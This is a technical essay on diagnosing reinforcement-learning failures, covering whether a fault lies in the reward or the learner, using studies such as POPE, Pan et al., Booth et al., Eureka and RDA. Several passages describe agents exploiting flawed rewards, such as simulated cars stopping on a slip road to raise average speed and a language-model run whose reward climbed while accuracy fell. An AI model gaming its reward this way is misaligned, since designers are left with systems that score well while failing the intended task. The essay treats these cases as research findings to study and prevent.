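The top 5% of a policy's episodes will beat its average even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose no policy could average more than 100, and a policy's returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, purely because of chance events in the environment. Its best 5% of episodes would average about 162, and the gap of 62 would be due entirely to luck.

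Berseth acknowledges that the estimates may be too high and checks this in deterministic versions of two MinAtar games, Breakout and Space Invaders. In these versions, replaying the best sequence of actions gives the same score every time, so luck in the environment can't explain the score. The best episodes still score far above the average return during training.

Some of that margin came from DQN's exploration, because the occasional random actions it takes during training can ruin a good episode. With random actions turned off, the learned policy's score in Breakout came close to the average of the top 5% of episodes, so DQN had evidently learned much more than its training scores reflected. Turning them off also helped in Space Invaders, but the policy still scored far below the single best episode. On HalfCheetah and Montezuma's Revenge, policies did poorly without their randomness.

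An engineer should therefore test the learned policy without exploration noise before concluding that optimisation failed. If the environment is random, the engineer can also freeze the policy, run it many times and average the top 5% of those runs. If that average matches the top 5% from training, the gap may be due to luck or to a policy that chooses the good behaviour only occasionally. The engineer still needs to look at what happened in the best episodes to tell these apart.

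Looking at those episodes can also reveal a bad reward, which the gap can't show because it measures return rather than the task metric. If the charger robot's highest-return episodes show it hovering beside the dock, closing the gap would only make it hover there more reliably.

### When every answer earns zero

A language model trained on mathematics problems explores by sampling different answers. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group earns the same reward, and on hard problems that reward is often zero. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in one widely used training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

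The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model answers correctly on 1% of attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is 8% in 8 attempts (pass@8) and 72% in 128 (pass@128). A model that nearly always fails may therefore produce enough correct answers to learn from if it gets more attempts.

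However, a run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Qu and colleagues built a set of hard problems by choosing only those on which the model failed all 128 attempts. When they evaluated the model on this set, it still had a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.42%. Chance could explain much of these successes, since a model with a 0.57% success rate on a problem has a 48% probability of failing 128 times in a row. A model may also look unable to solve an easy problem if it reaches the length limit before finishing.

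A high pass@k can also be misleading. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a pass@128 of 12%. A correct final answer shows that the model can earn the reward, but someone has to read the working to see whether the model solved the problem.

Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to these models. Qu and colleagues cite work arguing that it mainly amplifies abilities the model already has, and other work suggesting that careful design can mitigate this. They also cite studies that found training concentrates on problems the model can already solve, and say that pass@k often falls as a result, even while the training reward rises. If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies existing abilities, ordinary training would not teach the model to solve a problem with a pass@k near zero. But that conclusion depends on k, because a problem that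 looks unsolvable at k = 8 may be solvable at k = 1,000.

### Starting from part of the solution

Qu and colleagues first tried several standard ways of encouraging exploration on the hard problems. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less certain about its next word, solved no more problems than ordinary training and made the output increasingly random. Allowing larger updates towards rare successes had a similar effect. Training for pass@k did worse as k increased. Pass@k training can't create a first success, and it reduces the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers.

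Their own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, usually one written by a person:

1. Divide the solution at evenly spaced points and find the shortest opening from which the model can reach the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. Tell the model to study the partial solution and continue from it.
3. Train on an equal mixture of problems with and without these openings. The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the model never trains to reproduce the opening itself.

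The table gives results on the hard problems without any help at test time.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| Hard problems, ordinary training | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones, ordinary training | 8.22% | 23.81% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones, POPE | 14.32% | 38.93% |
| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones, ordinary training | 2.24% | 25.12% |
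| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones, POPE | 13.98% | 36.42% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone improved the model considerably, so it could learn to solve many of them. POPE's largest advantage came when the training set also contained easy problems. Qu and colleagues explain this by "ray interference", in which the learner keeps improving on problems where it already earns reward and neglects the others. Training on the hard problems alone would show an engineer that the mixture was holding the model back. Without that run, the engineer might attribute a pass@1 of 2.24% to exploration or the difficulty of the problems.

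The benefit varied on separate competition problems. With the larger set of easy problems, POPE raised pass@16 from 60.07% to 70.38% on HMMT 2025, a harder competition, but only from 83.79% to 84.31% on AIME 2025.

The first step of POPE is useful for diagnosis even without the training. If the model earns reward when it starts from a short opening of the reference solution, the checker accepts at least one of its answers and the model can finish the problem, so the difficulty is in reaching that point. If no opening helps, the model may lack the necessary knowledge, or the checker may be rejecting correct answers. Scoring the complete reference solution can help show whether the checker is at fault.

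A model that solves problems when given an opening may still fail without one. In another experiment, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer back to any part of the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. They think revisiting the opening teaches the model to reach similar points by itself, and that the instruction prevented this.

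## Changing the algorithm, the random seed and the training strength

Irpan's ten training runs on Pendulum differed only in the random seed, so the task could hardly explain why three of them failed. An engineer can run the same kind of test by holding the task specification fixed while changing the algorithm, the seed, the size of the network or the length of training. But many libraries treat γ as a setting of the learner, so switching libraries can change the specification without anyone noticing.

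### Reading the pattern of results

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Some runs do the task and earn more than the runs that fail | Learning algorithm |
| Some runs do the task but earn less than the runs that fail | Reward, or another part of the specification |
| Different algorithms learn the same unwanted behaviour, with a high return | Specification, unless a much higher return is available |
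| Every run fails with a low return | Still unclear |

If one run produces a policy that reliably succeeds, the observations and actions are good enough for the task and some policy satisfies the constraints, so the task is solvable as specified. The reward may still be wrong, though. In the 100/40/70 example, the learned robot docked in 70 attempts only because it was bad at maximising a reward whose optimal policy docked in 40. The engineer therefore has to compare returns as well as success rates.

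Algorithms differ in how they explore and update, so their failures often look different. If PPO and DQN both learn to hover beside the dock and both earn a high return, the most likely explanation is the reward they share. But whether a return is high again depends on the best return available. In the Swimmer task, a simulated robot has to propel itself through a fluid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a local optimum in which the robot curls up and flails for a return of about 130. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) lists similar returns after a million steps for two standard algorithms, about 110 for PPO and 120 for its predecessor, TRPO. The paper's own method, a form of random search, earned 361, so the similar returns from PPO and TRPO are not enough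 to show that the reward favours flailing. The random search method maximises the undiscounted total, while PPO and TRPO normally discount, so part of the difference could come from γ.

When every run fails with a low return, the cause could be a reward that no standard learner finds, a missing observation, conflicting constraints or a bug in the environment. Trying another algorithm is unlikely to reveal which, so the earlier tests are a better use of time.

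### How many seeds are enough

If each run succeeds with probability p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per run | All 3 fail | All 5 fail | All 10 fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 3 |

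Such success rates do occur. Mania and colleagues ran their random search with 100 seeds on each of six simulated robots. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of them but only 20% of the time on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Published work at the time commonly used three seeds, and on Walker2d all three would fail about half the time. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

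Some failing seeds only needed more training, while others led to locally optimal behaviour. On seeds where the humanoid learned slowly, it sometimes hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. An engineer should therefore extend a few of the failed runs before counting them all as failures.

Seeds can also make a useless change look effective. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If someone had edited the reward between the two groups, the edit would have seemed to matter. The experiment shows that such a difference can arise by chance but not how often, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways and some splits will look more different than others.

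In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. A reliable estimate of an algorithm's median score across the games took about 50–100 runs, whereas published papers typically used 3–10. Even with 100 runs each, two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

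Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single score. The range is calculated by resampling the runs many times and measuring how much the result varies, though it tends to be too narrow with only three runs. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and needs fewer runs than the median. It works well for comparing algorithms but can hide evidence needed for a diagnosis. If the charger robot docks in 20% of runs, the interquartile mean discards every success, because they all fall in the top quarter. Those successes would still be visible in a performance profile, which they also recommend and which plots the share of runs that beat each score.

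They also warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the absence of an effect. An engineer who edits the reward, retrains five times and finds no significant improvement hasn't shown that the original reward was fine. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of such errors. For a standard test at the 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ requires about

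n = 15.7 (σ/δ)²

runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If success rates vary by 5 percentage points between runs, this means 16 runs of each version to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Detecting a robot that sometimes docks is much cheaper than detecting a small improvement. Rankings of reward functions also barely correlate across learning algorithms, so a comparison of two rewards should include more than one algorithm.

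### The same algorithm in different code

Two implementations of the same algorithm may learn differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and hyperparameters, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. An engineer who had only the third implementation could easily have begun to suspect the task.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to such differences in code. They found nine details in the standard PPO program that the original description barely mentions or omits, such as normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They tested both algorithms with and without these details, training at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

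| Learner | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The details improved both algorithms on all three tasks. On Hopper, they raised the score by as much as 423 points, while switching algorithms changed it by at most 99. Engstrom and colleagues also removed PPO's best-known feature, a clipping rule meant to limit each change to the policy. With well-tuned details, PPO without clipping scored higher on every task than PPO with clipping but without the details. They conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO doesn't seem to matter significantly once the details are the same. That conclusion is too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both used the details, and the confidence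 intervals don't overlap.

An engineer who replaces TRPO from one library with PPO from another therefore changes many implementation details along with the algorithm. If the robot then docks, the fault was still in the learner, but the switch from TRPO to PPO may have had little to do with the fix. Two algorithms from the same library may share the same implementation details, so if both fail, that is weaker evidence that the reward is at fault.

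Some of these details change the reward before the learner uses it. The standard PPO program clips rewards to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Suppose a library clipped rewards at 5, without rescaling them first, in the grid with the +5 pit. The goal's +10 would count as 5, so the route to the goal would be worth 2.89 and the route to the pit still 4.00. Every algorithm in the library would then be right to choose the pit, although the written reward favours the goal. The fault would be in the learner's code, but the agreement between algorithms would suggest a bad specification. An unrelated implementation that doesn't clip the reward could reveal the mistake, if it explores well enough to find the goal.

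### Finding the faulty part of the learner

Once another seed or algorithm has solved the task, the engineer knows it is solvable but still has to find out why the original learner failed. Poor internal measurements may not explain the failure, because successful learners can have them too.

PPO and TRPO improve a policy by estimating its gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared estimates from about 2,000 steps of experience, the usual amount, with a much more precise estimate from ten million steps. The usual estimates correlated poorly with the precise one, and sometimes not at all or negatively, yet the agents kept improving. On Walker2d, the value network's predictions were off by about 50%, although it fitted its own training targets well. Even so, agents trained without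 a value network earned little more than a tenth as much reward. A value error of 50% in a failed run therefore doesn't explain the failure by itself, and the engineer should first check whether successful runs have the same error.

Ilyas and colleagues also examined the surrogate objective, a stand-in for the return that PPO and TRPO maximise at each update. Late in training, changes that raised the surrogate often lowered the return under the written reward. They call this return the "true reward", but it is not the designer's task metric. A rising surrogate with a falling return is therefore a learning failure, even though it looks like reward hacking on a graph. Collecting more experience for each update is a simple test for noisy gradients, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a claim that much of these algorithms' sensitivity disappears with more samples. However, PPO's surrogate remained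 misleading even when they estimated it from a large sample.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, isolated the parts of Q-learning by replacing some of them with exact calculations. They used eight small tasks whose correct Q-values they could compute. An engineer can apply their approach as follows:

1. Fit the network directly to the correct Q-values. If the fit is poor, the network is too small.
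2. Train the network with exact updates for every state and action. If it fails only now, the problem lies in learning from its own earlier estimates.
3. Replace the exact updates with sampled experience. A new failure at this stage points to too little data, or to overfitting the data.
4. Add the replay buffer and the agent's own exploration, which brings the learner close to an ordinary DQN.

Small networks often ended up well short of the best solution they could represent, so they failed at the second step as well as the first. More data led to better policies, while too many updates on the same data made them worse. Training targets that kept changing did little harm by themselves, although researchers often blame them for instability. Fu and colleagues saw Q-values grow out of control in only 0.9% of their experiments with networks. They confirmed some of these trends on larger simulated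 robots, but had no correct Q-values to compare with there.

### Simple baselines and tasks with known answers

A task may be easier than a failed run suggests, and the simplest way to check is random weight guessing, which fills a small network with random numbers and tests it without training it. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tried 10,000 networks of each of three designs on five classic control tasks. On CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, more than 3% of the simplest networks solved the task. At that rate, 100 guesses have a 95% chance of including a solution, so a learner that can't solve CartPole almost certainly has a bug or bad settings. If no guess solves a harder task, the engineer learns little, because good policies may just be rare.

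Mania and colleagues' random search learns without a neural network or any estimate of value. It makes random changes to the weights of a linear policy, tries each change in both directions and moves the weights towards the better results. It works so differently from PPO that the two are unlikely to share bugs.

A learning algorithm can fail in ways that resemble a bad reward. The standard Humanoid reward includes a bonus of 5 points for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Random search often learned to stand still, although this is far from optimal under the standard reward. Mania and colleagues found walking policies that earn more than 11,500 by removing the bonus during training and restoring it for evaluation. They suspect that the designers added the bonus to help algorithms that choose actions at random, since random actions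 keep the robot moving anyway. The bonus could therefore help those algorithms even though it led random search to stand still.

A task with a known answer is useful for checking an implementation. Mania and colleagues recommend the linear quadratic regulator, a control problem whose optimal policy can be calculated from a formula when the dynamics are known. Their random search method came close to the optimum on a difficult version of this problem.

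Even smaller probe tasks can test one part of the learner at a time. With γ = 0.99, the correct results are easy to work out by hand:

| Probe task | Correct result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no choice, reward of 1 | Value of 1 | Value estimates |
| One step, no choice, reward equal to the observation (1 or −1) | Value equal to the observation | Whether the network receives its input |
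| Two steps, no choice, reward of 1 at the end | Value of 0.99 at the start | Discounting and the end of the episode |
| One step, two actions that pay 1 and 0 | Always the action that pays 1 | Policy updates |
| One step, the observation determines which action pays | The paying action every time | Input and policy updates together |

If the learner misses the signal that an episode has ended and adds the value of the next episode's first state, its estimate at the start of the two-step task settles near 50 instead of 0.99. The same bug in the charger robot's learner could stay hidden for weeks, because nobody knows what the robot's values should be. Passing every probe doesn't show that the hyperparameters are right, since they may work on a two-step task and fail on a long one. The bsuite experiments cover some of the range between these probes and a real task.

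### Making the learner stronger

If training is the only problem, a stronger learner should eventually earn a higher return and do better on the task metric. If the return rises while the task metric falls, the newer policy ranks higher under the reward, although the designer would prefer the older one. Poor learning can't explain this, because the learner found a policy with a higher return.

However, the policy that maximizes the reward may still be good. In the grid with the +5 pit, further training could turn an agent that wanders to the goal in 16 steps into one that heads straight for the pit. Its return would rise, but the direct route to the goal would earn still more. The evidence for a specification gap is stronger if the task metric keeps falling as the learner approaches the best possible return.

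Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents trained on deliberately flawed rewards behave as they become more capable. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They measured task performance with a separate "true reward".

| Change to the agent | Tested on | Written reward | True reward |
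|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | All nine rewards | Generally rose | Fell for five of the nine |
| Longer training | One Riverraid reward | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| More precise actions | One traffic reward | Roughly flat | Fell |
| More accurate observations | One COVID-19 reward | Roughly flat | Fell slightly |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never reached their destinations. The flaw in the reward had been hidden because the smaller networks were too weak to exploit it, as happens with a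 negative learning gap.

For four of the five rewards, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size. Tests on small networks would have given little warning. Checking whether the two rewards usually agree would have given little warning either, since they had a strong positive correlation in most cases.

More precise actions and more accurate observations change the specification under the definitions used here, so the task stays the same only in the first two rows of the table. In the last two rows, the written reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, which suggests that the written reward barely distinguishes a good policy from a worse one.

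The test can also miss a flaw. Four of the nine rewards caused no drop in true reward as the network grew, perhaps because their errors were too small to affect the best policy. One of these four gave too little weight to smooth movement in Riverraid, but longer training did reduce the true reward in that case. An engineer should therefore vary more than one kind of strength. Since Pan and colleagues made all nine rewards flawed on purpose, their results can't show how often the test would wrongly flag a sound reward.

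The same pattern appears in language-model training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It advises engineers who see this to examine the parts of the reward separately and audit the model's behaviour. Memorisation can produce similar curves even with a perfect reward, because a model may improve on its training problems while getting worse on new ones. Engineers can rule this out by measuring reward and accuracy on the same problems.

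The test set also has to be large enough. In another of Verma's experiments, the models' ranking changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500, so an apparent fall in accuracy on the smaller set could easily be noise.

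## How practitioners and automated tools assign blame

Many engineers change the reward, retrain and see whether the agent improves. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. This method makes it hard to tell faults in the reward from faults in the learner, because the designer judges each reward by how one learner performs with it.

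### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food and water that Singh and colleagues had used. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is again the number of steps without hunger. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it still can't eat while thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The food and water are in different corners, chosen at random for each new agent.

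A reward function in this task is a list of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1].

A learning context is an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment without its reward. By the paper's definition, a reward r₁ is overfitted to a context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

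where M(r, D₁) is the expected task metric of agents trained on r in that context, and D is a wider range of contexts. In other words, r₁ is better where the designer tuned it and worse on average elsewhere. Its optimal policy may still be the right one. But if someone later switches to a different algorithm, performance may drop, and the new algorithm will look worse than it is.

To measure how common this is, Booth and colleagues ranked rewards by task metric in one context and compared that ranking with the one from another context. They tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning at different settings. They also tested 107 rewards written by participants in the study described below, using four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a refinement of DQN) and A2C (an actor-critic method). A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

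| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
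| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.11, a pair of rewards ranks in the same order under both learning rates about 55% of the time, ignoring ties, which is barely better than chance.

The learning-rate comparison is easier to interpret than the three γ comparisons, because γ is also part of the task. The scores sum the task metric over all of training, so a reward that produces the right behaviour slowly ranks below one that produces it quickly. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each score averages only ten runs.

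Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases, and noise doesn't explain them. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN totaled 232,055 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 per episode, while A2C totaled 107. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 per episode for DDQN and 3 for A2C. The gap roughly halved, as expected when the largest of many differences is retested, but remained large and statistically significant. An engineer who had only the A2C runs might well have started rewriting the reward.

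For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, without any shaping.

### What 30 experts submitted

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for the same task. To grade each reward separately from the learning algorithm, they used value iteration to find the reward's optimal policy at the participant's own γ. They counted the reward as valid if this policy did as well on the task metric as the optimal policy for the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

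Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that no learning algorithm could make work in every layout.

The set-up made this fault easy to miss. A third of the possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so a participant who trained the minimum of three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. A participant who did see one would have watched the same reward work for some agents and fail for others, which looks just like an unstable learning algorithm.

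Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the adjacent layouts. They retrained agents on all their rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one algorithm achieved at least 20,000 more hunger-free steps (4 more per episode) with a reward the participant had dropped than with the one they submitted. One participant dropped a reward that averaged 28 hunger-free steps per episode with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 0.2.

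The 68% figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because each final choice had many chances to lose. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice was compared with three others under three algorithms, for a total of nine comparisons. The test also did not account for which algorithm the participant had chosen, and the submitted reward may have been the best one for that algorithm. The study encouraged participants to tune rewards to their chosen algorithm by paying a $10 bonus for the ten best-performing combinations of reward and learner.

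The evidence on shaping is more direct, since 97% of the participants shaped their reward even though any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone.

All these results come from one small gridworld with a known task metric. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, including seven undergraduates, and they had only an hour. The first 12 struggled so much with a 6 × 6 grid that the researchers gave the rest a 4 × 4 one. Engineers with more experience and time might make fewer mistakes, but they work on tasks where mistakes are harder to see.

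### A reward for drinking forever

One participant, P25, submitted the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reasoning sounds sensible as a ranking of single states.

Adding up the rewards for a trip to the food shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and the agent becomes thirsty after ten steps of eating.

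| Behaviour over 28 steps | Reward |
|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Total for the trip | 3.7 |
| Stay at the water and drink | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |

This is a lucky trip, too. The agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty only 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time.

Lowering the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't fix the reward. Drinking would then earn nothing, but an agent that goes to eat and turns back as soon as it gets thirsty would average about four steps of eating and six steps of thirsty walking per trip. That totals about −2, so it would do better to keep drinking. Under the task metric, the same trip earns about 4 and drinking earns 0, so the agent should go and eat. Another participant, P23, understood this problem and pointed out that penalising thirst makes a positive reward at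 the water even worse.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants rated states one at a time, as P25 did, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They consider this habit the main cause of the invalid rewards. The mistake isn't new, and Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls.

P25's agent sits at the water and never eats because the reward favours that behaviour. This looks like an exploration failure, so the natural response would be to add exploration or train for longer, but neither would help.

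### Faults in code and in training logs

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) studied the faults that developers find in their own programs. For *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, they reviewed 329 Stack Overflow questions and 432 closed issues from the code repositories of four reinforcement learning frameworks. Filtering left 27 faulty examples, which they sorted into 11 types. They then checked this classification in a survey of 19 developers and researchers.

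In one example, a developer's DQN agent was stuck at a low reward on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The accepted answer attributed this to a lack of exploration, since the agent always chose the action its network rated highest. The fix was to choose a random action with probability 2^(−n/30) in episode n, which is 50% after 30 episodes and 0.1% after 300. The reward function was fine, although the developer had described the symptom as a low reward.

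These 27 examples can't show how often the specification is to blame. Nikanjam and colleagues set out to study faults in implementing algorithms, and they dropped every case whose root cause was unclear. In those cases, developers would most need help deciding whether the reward or the learner was at fault. They also kept only questions with an accepted answer, which excluded 1,743 of the 2,072 questions their search found.

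Nikanjam and colleagues used their fault types to build DRLinter, a tool that inspects a DQN program's code without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of them with planted faults, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. Every test program was faulty, so these results don't show how often the tool would raise a false alarm on a sound one.

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, 2024) presents a tool that monitors a program while it trains. RLExplorer compares the training record with what normal learning should look like, then logs warnings with possible solutions. In a test with 15 experts and developers, it identified 3.6 times more defects than manual debugging did. That ratio doesn't show what share of all the defects the tool found, which would be about 72% if manual debugging found a fifth of them, but only 18% if it found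 a twentieth.

Both tools check mainly for faults in the learning algorithm. If the charger robot is rewarded for hovering beside the dock, the code can be correct and the training curves can look healthy, because the agent is learning to get more reward. A report of no faults from either tool is weak evidence that the reward is to blame, and no evidence that the reward is correct.

### Systems that always rewrite the reward

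Automated reward design makes the opposite assumption. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) reads the environment's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains an agent on each reward, and a separate task metric scores the agents.
3. The system returns the best reward to the language model, along with a record of how each term of the reward and the task metric changed during training.
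4. The language model writes 16 revised rewards, and the process repeats for a total of five rounds.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which adds a visual check. GPT-5 splits the task into subtasks, looks at images of the trained robot's behaviour and grades each subtask as a success, partial success or failure. It then revises the reward in response to the failures.

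Neither Eureka nor RDA tests whether the reward was at fault. Eureka keeps the PPO settings fixed, so only the reward can change. RDA's instructions to GPT-5 list three possible causes of poor performance, all of them faults in the reward: a missing or blocked reward signal, one term overshadowing the others, and terms that are too small or have stopped increasing. RDA's next instructions are to revise the reward, with no option to keep the old one and change the exploration, the network or the length of training.

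Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward can perform very differently with other algorithms or hyperparameters. This is one of their reasons for giving the language model a detailed training record, and removing that record lowered the average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks. Using the record also means that Eureka fits its rewards to one learner, which Booth and colleagues warn about. That may not matter to a team that only wants a working policy from that learner, but it means that an improved score does not prove the old reward was wrong.

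One of Eureka's experiments shows how a sound reward can appear to fail. Ma and colleagues wanted a simulated hand to spin a pen, but an agent trained from scratch on Eureka's reward couldn't complete a single spin. Another agent first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then trained on the spinning task with the same reward, and could spin the pen many times in a row. The first agent's failure was therefore a learning failure. A system that could only edit rewards couldn't have added the earlier training that fixed it.

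### The 2026 results

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with their own version of Eureka, giving both the same language model, learning algorithm and computing budget. They used 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured success by each benchmark's own test of whether the robot finished the task. To measure alignment, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos of the robot matched the written instructions.

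| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human, with shaping | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher HumanoidBench scores for the shaped human rewards (0.08 and 0.25) than the table does, but the results for the individual tasks match the table.

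RDA's advantage is clearest when the robot finishes the task in the wrong way. In one HumanoidBench task, the robot has to push a package to a target with its hands. Eureka's robot succeeded 95% of the time but often threw the package. An early RDA robot leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected this in the images and revised the reward so that moving the package earned reward only if both hands were touching it. It was reasonable to blame the reward here, because the robot was completing the task and the reward had allowed it to do so without using its hands properly.

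Lee and colleagues also added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time, on this task and on one where a robot arm plugs in a charger. Visual analysis raised average success from 0.55 to 0.83 and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so watching the behaviour helps choose a better reward.

### What the revisions can miss

On the HumanoidBench door task, the success rate was zero with all four kinds of reward. When every run fails, the results don't identify the cause, and revising the reward again tests only one possible cause.

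In the basketball task, Lee and colleagues consistently found that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws. They suggest adding the current subtask to the policy's input, but RDA can't do this because it edits only the reward. By the benchmark's success check, RDA's robot never scored, yet GPT-4.1 gave it a perfect alignment rating. The rating is supposed to account for whether the robot achieved the goal, so either the rating or the check must be wrong. Without basketball, RDA's average alignment on HumanoidBench falls from 0.70 to 0.60, still ahead of Eureka's 0.46.

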